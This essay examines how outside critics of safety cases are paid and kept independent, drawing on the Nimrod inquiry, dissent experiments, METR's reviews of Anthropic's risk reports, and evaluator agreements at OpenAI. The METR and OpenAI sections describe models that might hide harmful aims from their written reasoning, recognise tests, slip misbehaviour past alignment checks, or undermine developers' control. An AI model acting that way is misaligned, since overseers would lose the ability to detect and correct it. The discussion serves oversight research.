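On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, a large defence company, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had produced its safety case, with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser. The official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case contained many errors and missed the main dangers.

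According to findings quoted by the defence news site Bruxelles2 (2009), the inquiry traced much of this to a widespread belief among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. But a good record can hide a serious flaw. If a flaw had a 2 per cent chance of causing a fatal fire each year, there would still be a 55 per cent chance of no such fire in 30 years (0.98³⁰).

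An independent adviser should have questioned that assumption. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the inquiry regretted that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". It held QinetiQ partly responsible for the failure of the safety case. QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report. BAE Systems, which the inquiry blamed more heavily, said nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

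The ministry also made it easy for the errors to go uncorrected. Its project team put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully, according to the inquiry findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The team also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ served as an independent adviser, but it seems nobody was clearly assigned to try to prove the safety case wrong.

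None of these findings suggests that QinetiQ kept quiet to protect its fee. The inquiry described complacency and poor management, and a larger fee or a different payer might not have changed either. A contract that specified the work could have helped. For a safety case about an AI model, the contract might require the critic to read the underlying test reports, list the most plausible ways the model could cause a catastrophe, and identify the evidence against each one. The company or foundation could withhold part of the fee until the critic had done this.

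The Nimrod disaster shows that independent advice can fail badly, but not how often. It is a single case, and accidents that a paid adviser prevented attract no inquiry. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

One way to prevent this sort of complacency is to pay someone to argue that the system is unsafe, whatever they privately believe. This devil's advocate doesn't need to worry about seeming disloyal, because disagreeing is their job. But other people may not take the disagreement seriously.

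Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on whether it matters if people think a dissenter is sincere. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned that two other people shared her preference for a small sum. In some groups, another person argued for a large sum. Participants were told either that this was the dissenter's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

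In earlier work comparing devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, devil's advocates seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They tested devil's advocates known to agree with their assigned position, others known to disagree with it, and others whose real opinion was unknown. A sincere dissenter did better than all three. Apparently even someone who believes an argument loses some influence by presenting it as an assigned role.

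Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate has no honest answer when a manager asks what evidence would change her mind, whereas a sincere critic does, and the manager may then have to go and find that evidence.

These experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it, not whether sincere critics find deeper flaws. An assigned critic might find just as many. Devil's advocates can also be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against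 a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Since one bad assumption can make a safety case fail, the extra time might be worthwhile.

A funder could therefore look for people who already doubt a safety case and pay them a flat fee to explain why. A flat fee would leave them free to change their minds. If no qualified doubter is available, an assigned critic is probably better than none, though the company's managers may find her easier to ignore.

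### Anonymity and confidentiality

Frank criticism can be risky for junior researchers like those ERROR tries to recruit, and anonymity removes some of that risk. An anonymous critic can't lose a job offer over a harsh report unless the company works out who she is. But she also gets no public credit for a good report, and a careless one does less damage to her reputation. Reputation motivated the tenured referees at the Journal of Public Economics more than a gift card did, so anonymity could reduce some critics' effort.

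A foundation could get some of both benefits by learning the critic's name but withholding it from the company. The foundation could then check her expertise and conflicts of interest, and decide whether to hire her again. This works less well in a small field. If only a dozen people could have written a particular objection, and the company knows most of them well, it may guess her name from the argument alone. The critic might therefore leave out her most original point for fear of being identified.

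None of the trials described so far compared signed criticism with anonymous criticism, so it is unclear how much being named affects critics' candour. A foundation could measure this by telling a random half of the critics it recruits that the company will see their names. Critics who strongly object to being named should be able to withdraw, and the foundation should count how many do.

Confidentiality terms can also keep a critic from speaking freely. A critic reviewing a safeguard against biological weapons may need to see material that nobody should publish, so some restrictions are reasonable. But a company that can delete dangerous details can often delete embarrassing ones too, unless the agreement specifies exactly what the company may remove. A critic who expects the company to delete a passage may also leave it out herself.

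The timing of payment can make this worse. If the company controls publication and owes the fee only when the report is published, a critic who has already done three weeks' work has a strong reason to write something the company will publish. A safer agreement would make the fee due on delivery, give the company a short deadline for requesting specific deletions, and let the critic tell readers how many deletions the company requested and why she disagreed with any of them.

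## Outside review of AI companies' risk reports and safety cases

METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, accepts free use of Anthropic's models but takes no fee. It has still said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments did not support its conclusion, and that another report made progress sound slower than it probably was. So reviewers can be frank about a company that doesn't pay them. We can't tell from these reviews whether a fee would have made METR milder or more thorough, because none of them was paid for.

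### How a review works

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for what Anthropic's safety policy might later require. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how Anthropic and METR worked together.

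The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team its full draft, including the passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that METR knew about every unusual model ability that could affect the risk. METR wanted Anthropic's employees to be able to read the answers because they might notice a false one.

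METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a small sample, but the possibility of interviews gives a company some reason to answer carefully.

One of METR's questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company's overseers check it for signs of bad intentions. If training discourages a model from writing down suspicious thoughts, their absence is weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of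 its report. A critic with only the public report could have raised the same worry but could not have found out whether it was justified.

METR also checked the passages that Anthropic removed, most of which were technical details about training. It reported that the removals were reasonable and that Anthropic had marked them all. Readers can't judge this for themselves, so the check is useful even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

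Anthropic read METR's review before publication because the two organisations had signed a non-disclosure agreement. It made no changes. METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for confidential information and would not try to approve the conclusions. A reviewer who trusted the company less would want that understanding written into the contract.

### October 2025: nearly half the objections disappeared

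METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have harmful aims that never appeared in its written reasoning, and might recognise a test without thinking about it. This is close to the defeater in the short safety case at the start. METR thought this possibility cast meaningful doubt on Anthropic's tests, but was less worried because the model's abilities were limited.

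METR graded every objection by how much it mattered to the conclusion. A minor objection was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant one created real uncertainty about a claim but didn't change the conclusion, and a critical one would probably affect the conclusion itself. Funders could ask any critic to use these grades as a practical measure of depth.

METR's published review contained nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version had contained 17 minor and six significant issues, but Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication. Someone who read only the published review would have counted 12 issues instead of 23, and might have concluded that METR was an undemanding critic. When a company responds well to a draft review, the final review looks milder, so a funder needs to see the first draft to judge the critic fairly.

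### March 2026: a review of both versions

METR partly solved this problem in its next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the report it had received on 11 February and another of the version Anthropic revised by 3 March, and recommended that people read the first review. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on the same answers.

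METR's main objection was again that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests. This time METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and it inferred that other, similar behaviour might have gone undetected. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

METR would have been less confident of this if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence about how dangerous the model was, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. A critic judging whether the release was justified should therefore ignore it. A funder should tell critics whether to judge the company's original decision or the risk as it looks today.

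### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

The same question arose when METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

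METR objected most to a survey of how people used the model. It thought the survey had too few participants, and criticised the wording of the questions and the limited choice of answers. For example, if none of 20 surveyed employees thought the model could replace a researcher, as many as 14 per cent of all employees could plausibly think so, even if the 20 were a random sample. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

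METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this could be dangerous too. Anyone with the data could confirm the first problem, so it would suit a small bounty. The second is much more fundamental, because it would apply even if the survey had been perfect.

Anthropic prepared changes to the report. METR again published reviews of both the original version and the planned changes, and recommended reading the review of the original.

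### November 2026: a private estimate and a public one

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

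METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public "less than two", which was consistent with 1.97 but might have led readers to imagine something like 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI doubling the rate of progress, and METR thought the models might already have crossed it.

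This is probably METR's most candid objection, because METR suggested that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than its private estimate. Only someone who had read both versions could have made it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It is unclear whether METR's review influenced that decision.

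METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day as the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over 11 weeks, and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. At the $400 a day that the critic in the earlier example charged, that much labour would cost about $55,000, more than five times the foundation's $10,000.

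METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the earlier one. On the main benchmark, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

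Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research might help others do the same. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what METR believes and roughly how much of its case is missing, but another expert can't tell whether its reasoning is sound.

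### Who pays METR

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR "does not accept compensation for any of this work". Donations fund METR. In October 2024 it announced support through the Audacious Project, which gathers donations for large charitable projects. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

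Donors fund the salaries of METR's reviewers, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. METR's record is therefore evidence about critics paid by a third party. We can learn little from it about people who criticise AI companies in their spare time, or about critics whom the companies pay.

METR does accept model access and free tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for use) from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In the November assessment, METR mostly used Anthropic's free tokens to analyse data.

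Access to the developers may matter more than the tokens. METR lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If an American company stopped cooperating, METR could still test the company's public models but could not interview its staff or read its private risk reports.

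Suppose continued access is worth $500,000 a year to a reviewer, and a harsh report would lower her chance of keeping it by 10 percentage points. Her expected loss from writing one is $50,000, about four times that of the critic in the previous section, who hoped for $30,000 of future work. A reviewer who refuses all payment can therefore still have a strong reason to please the company.

Working with several companies reduces this pressure, because losing one partner matters less to a reviewer who has others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But if all of a reviewer's partners dislike harsh reports, she has the same reason to be careful with each of them.

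### Shared funders and personal ties

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to review it fairly. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of a network of organisations that includes METR's backers. If so, METR would have an indirect reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which contradicts METR's statement that it takes no compensation.

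The weaker claim deserves an answer even if the stronger one is wrong. How much it matters depends on what share of METR's budget comes from donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic, and on whether those donors would punish METR for a harsh review. Some might welcome one, because they fund METR to make AI safer. A list of METR's largest donors and any stakes they hold in AI companies would help readers judge.

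Bass's argument is also hard to test against METR's reviews. He believes that METR has too much to lose by harming Anthropic, but also that the network profits from making AI sound frightening, so either a lenient review or an alarming one would fit his argument. To test it, we would need a reviewer without these ties to examine the same evidence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and focuses on personal ties. His best evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. He thinks METR as a whole would probably have to stand aside if its staff were held to accountants' rules.

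METR says on its website that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. It reduces conflicts of interest where it can, and says its reports will disclose any that remain. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias, but it doesn't make a reviewer more willing to upset friends. The forensic experts in the previous section were poor at recognising their own bias, so METR's staff may not know how much these ties affect them.

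However, the field is small, and someone who understands how Anthropic trains its models has probably worked with people who now work there. If a funder excluded everyone with a friend at an AI company, the remaining reviewers might be independent but unable to find the main defeater. The funder could instead exclude only people with close relationships, such as partners and recent colleagues, and pair an expert insider with a reviewer from another field.

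Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has over it. More money from donors would help with staffing, but only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from withdrawing that authority.

### New agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's terms changed between its two reviews of the August report. For the first, published in October, Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. That review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose any such removal.

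On 15 October, Anthropic announced the new approach, which gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their findings. It can still require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

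OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of one reviewer's terms. The table compares those terms with two arrangements at Anthropic.

| Reviewer | Money | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee, but free tokens, equipment and workspace | Six people with "employee-like" access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some removals |
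| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Staff work inside the company to test its newest models and safeguards | No common standard for what it must report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but free computing, devices and workspace | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request removals, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

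The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it finds a flaw there that no released model has, the public won't learn the details. However, the complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and removals. Transluce can therefore be fully candid with people who have some authority over the company.

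Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

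That right makes silence somewhat informative. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a safety test was faulty, and OpenAI won't confirm it. Readers won't learn about the fault, but they will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to Apollo's conclusion, and they should then trust that conclusion a little less.

### What OpenAI's reviewers will examine

OpenAI has designed these assessments to complement its safety cases, and Apollo's task looks much like reviewing one. It will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control:

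- Training did not encourage the models to do this.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Overseers would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another to different degrees. If overseers could not detect the reasoning, the lack of known attempts inside the company would be less reassuring, but records of how OpenAI trained the models might still support the first claim. To use her time well, a reviewer should therefore examine the fourth claim closely before spending weeks on the third.

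METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will also see safety case documents and records of past tests. These arrangements give critics more information than a published document would, but OpenAI has largely decided which questions they will ask.

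Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It intends to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

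Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible reviewers, but argued that the pilot did not keep Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. A possible takeover could influence a reviewer far more than a fee, though refusing one suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

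### What counts as independent

AI companies and their reviewers have few shared rules about payment. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that reviewers should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a large consultancy, shows how hard this is to apply. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Anthropic said the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so it has a business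 relationship to protect even if the evaluation contract is a small part of its income.

Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest without waiting for a government fund. It could pay several years' fees in advance to an outside body, which would choose the reviewer and decide whether to renew the contract. Other companies could join later. Anthropic would still pay for the reviews, but it could no longer punish a harsh one by ending the payments.

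As of September, there was no common standard for what reviewers inside AI companies may see or must report, but one now seems to be developing. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among the company's protocols. A cooling-off period can stop a reviewer from moving straight into a job at the company she reviewed, and the prospect of such a job may tempt her more than a fee would.

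### Comparing paid and unpaid reviewers

METR has criticised Anthropic's arguments, but it agreed in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026 that the risk under review was low. It has not yet had to tell the public that one of Anthropic's models is too dangerous to use. That would be harder than calling a survey weak, because it could mean opposing the release of a product worth billions of dollars. We don't know how METR or Anthropic would behave in that case.

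Anthropic also volunteered for these reviews. A company that invites criticism may take it better than one that doesn't, so reviewers of other companies might have more trouble getting answers or publishing objections. METR's good experience with Anthropic is weak evidence about what would happen if a law required every AI company to accept a reviewer.

Anthropic now has both paid and unpaid reviewers, so it could roughly compare them. It could give METR, which is unpaid, and Accenture, which is paid, the same draft risk report and the same access, and ask each to write a review without seeing the other's. Independent experts could then grade the objections for depth without knowing who wrote them. If Accenture kept missing objections that would embarrass Anthropic but found the others as often as METR did, its fee or its other business with Anthropic would be a likely cause. If it missed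 both kinds equally often, METR's greater experience with AI models would be a better explanation.

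## Judging critiques and choosing how to pay

Paying for good criticism requires a judge who can recognise it. If the judge can't tell a sound objection from a plausible mistake, a bonus for quality will reward critics for sounding right. Experts seem to be unreliable judges of this kind of work unless they are confident and the difference in quality is large, and AI models are worse. Some payment schemes depend on the judge much more than others, so the judge's reliability should affect which scheme a funder chooses.

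### How many planted errors reviewers find

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the British Medical Journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none.

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger study in 2008, using three papers that reported medical trials. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined it, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, or about a third. They were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study.

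Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials' results were inconsistent and a modest benefit is still possible. In the one trial that recorded time, a review took a little under two hours with or without training. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a more promising idea, an extra review that checks a paper against reporting guidelines, but the improvement was small and uncertain.

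Neither planted-error study had a paid group, so we don't know how many more errors reviewers would have found if they had been paid. Someone with three weeks to spend on a safety case should do better than someone with two hours. But if each reviewer still had a 30 per cent chance of noticing the main defeater, a funder would need seven reviewers for a 90 per cent chance that at least one would notice it, and more if they tend to miss the same things.

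A judge has an easier job than these reviewers did, because the critic has already said where the problem is. The judge only has to decide whether the critic is right and how much the problem matters.

### Rating an objection

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short arguments about AI safety, ethics, politics and other subjects where nobody can look up the answer. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. "Centrality" measures how important the disputed point is to the argument, and "strength" measures how successfully the critique attacks that point. Multiplying these two ratings gives a score close to what we call depth.

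One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise is only about what she believes, and a person who rejects all morality could accept it. Another critique is that the second premise isn't purely factual, since anyone who calls all her beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. The three experts gave the mistaken critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, and the correct one between 0.95 and 1.

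Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9, presumably because the critique is clear, addresses the main issue directly and resembles a well-known objection to arguments of this kind. A human judge in a hurry might make the same mistake.

Experts can also agree on an overall score for different reasons. Four experts gave an objection to a voting system overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35, but their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise against using strength or centrality separately. Multiplying the two also has an advantage over AI-Plans' method of averaging marks for accuracy and clarity, because a well-written objection to a side issue can't score highly.

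Rating a short argument and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. A 100-page safety case would take far longer, because the judge has to know what else supports the conclusion before deciding whether an objection is central.

### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were.

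Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. But among researchers who said they were strongly confident after a discussion, it was 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree 77 per cent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

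That estimate uses a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion, and sometimes a different person scored each of the two. The figure is 83 per cent for pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals, but that covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures are based on confident judgements about large differences in quality, so a judge comparing fairly similar critiques will probably do worse.

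The recorded discussions help to explain the disagreements. In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on future models. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 17 per cent arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because someone didn't know about earlier work. A funder can reduce misreadings by having judges talk to each other or to the critic. It can do little about different expectations beyond choosing judges who hold a range of them.

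The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time when it used as much reasoning as it could, and 48 per cent when it used little. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so 60 per cent is only narrowly better than guessing. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

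One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong thought that both the people and the models had too few resources to judge the proposals well. The people had about ten minutes per proposal for individual reading and discussion combined, and the models couldn't search the web. People might judge better with more time and models with web search, and a funder that pays judges properly could provide both.

The models also made identifiable mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on pairs that answered different questions, where directness mattered less. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers.

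### What happens when the judge is wrong

Suppose a foundation receives 1,000 objections to a safety case and 100 of them are sound. Assume that its judge is equally accurate on sound and unsound objections. The table shows the results if the judge is right 77 per cent or 60 per cent of the time. The figures of 1,000 and 100 are invented.

| Judge's accuracy | Sound objections accepted | Unsound objections accepted | Share of accepted objections that are sound |
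|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 77 of 100 | 207 of 900 | 27% |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 14% |

Even the better judge accepts far more unsound objections than sound ones, because most of the objections are unsound. If the foundation pays $1,000 for each accepted objection, it spends $284,000, including $207,000 for unsound ones.

This also changes who will want to take part. In the earlier bounty example, nearly all junk critiques earned nothing. Here, each one has a 23 per cent chance of acceptance with the better judge and earns $230 on average, or $400 with the worse judge. Anyone who can have a language model write a critique for $5 therefore has an incentive to submit hundreds.

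The foundation could require a deposit that critics lose if the judge rejects their objection. With the better judge, a $300 deposit would make junk unprofitable (0.23 × $1,000 − 0.77 × $300 is about −$1), while a critic with a sound objection would still make about $700 on average. With the worse judge, the deposit would have to be $667 to have the same effect, and many honest critics couldn't afford to risk that much.

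A second judge would help more. If two judges are each right 77 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently and must both accept an objection, they accept 59 sound objections and 48 unsound ones. Just over half of the accepted objections are then sound, but the foundation loses 41 other sound ones. The judges' mistakes probably won't be independent, because judges with the same training may find the same wrong objection convincing.

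Better critics would help about as much as a second judge. If 300 of the 1,000 objections were sound instead of 100, 59 per cent of those accepted by a single judge with 77 per cent accuracy would be sound, and the judge would still reject only 23 per cent of the sound ones. This is another reason to screen critics before paying them.

The figures of 77 and 60 per cent are only a stand-in for a judge's accuracy, because Baig and colleagues measured agreement about which of two research proposals was better. Experts who agree can all be wrong, and someone who can reliably pick the better of two objections may still not know whether either is sound. The calculation shows how much accuracy matters, but a funder would have to measure its own judges' accuracy.

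It should measure accuracy on sound and unsound work separately. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether AI models could distinguish research proposals that experts had judged sound from those they had judged unsound. With an ordinary prompt, an older open model, LLaMA 3.3, approved every sound proposal but rejected only 5 per cent of the unsound ones. A judge like that would accept 951 of our 1,000 objections, so the foundation would learn almost nothing. When prompted to be more aggressive, the model rejected 56 per cent of the unsound proposals but approved only 74 per cent of the sound ones.

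### Letting a model do the triage

A funder with 1,000 objections might still want a model to discard the worst ones before anybody reads them. If 100 of the objections are sound and the model is right 60 per cent of the time, 420 would remain, including 60 sound ones. A random selection of 420 would include about 42 sound ones. The model therefore does better than chance, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it discards the one objection that defeats the safety case.

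The risk may be greatest for the most valuable objections. If models rank critiques higher when they closely follow the invitation, as they did with proposals that answered the question directly, they will tend to rank unexpected objections too low. Critics would also soon learn which kinds of critique the models rank highly.

Models seem safer to use for jobs where a mistake does little harm or is easy to notice. They can group duplicates, check arithmetic, confirm that a quoted passage appears in the safety case, and suggest a reading order. The funder should then read a random sample of, say, 50 objections from the bottom of the list to see how many are sound. If none are, the share of sound objections at the bottom is probably below 6 per cent. If the bottom holds 500 objections, as many as 30 could still be sound.

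### Paying reviewers when nobody knows the answer

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward honest ratings without checking whether the ratings are right. Their method, called peer prediction, pays each reviewer according to how well her report predicts another reviewer's.

Suppose Ana and Ben separately judge the same objection. As before, 10 per cent of objections are sound and each of them is right 77 per cent of the time. If Ana thinks the objection is sound, there is a 27 per cent chance that it is, and a 38 per cent chance that Ben will also call it sound. If she thinks it is unsound, the chance that Ben will call it sound falls to 25 per cent. The foundation works out these chances in advance, so Ana only has to say "sound" or "unsound". It then pays her

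$100 × (1 − (x − p)²)

where p is the chance of Ben saying "sound" that goes with her report, and x is 1 if he does say it and 0 if he doesn't. The table shows her pay.

| Ana's report | Ben says "sound" | Ben says "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | $61 | $86 |
| "Unsound" | $43 | $94 |

If Ana thinks the objection is sound, she expects to earn $76.53 by saying so and $74.86 by saying it is unsound. She also expects to earn more by answering honestly if she thinks it is unsound. If the foundation just paid them for agreeing, she would do better to say "unsound" every time, because Ben will probably say that whatever she thinks. Peer prediction corrects for this by making her gain from matching Ben larger when he gives the less common answer. Matching him earns her $18 more than not matching him if he says "sound", but only $8 more if he says "unsound".

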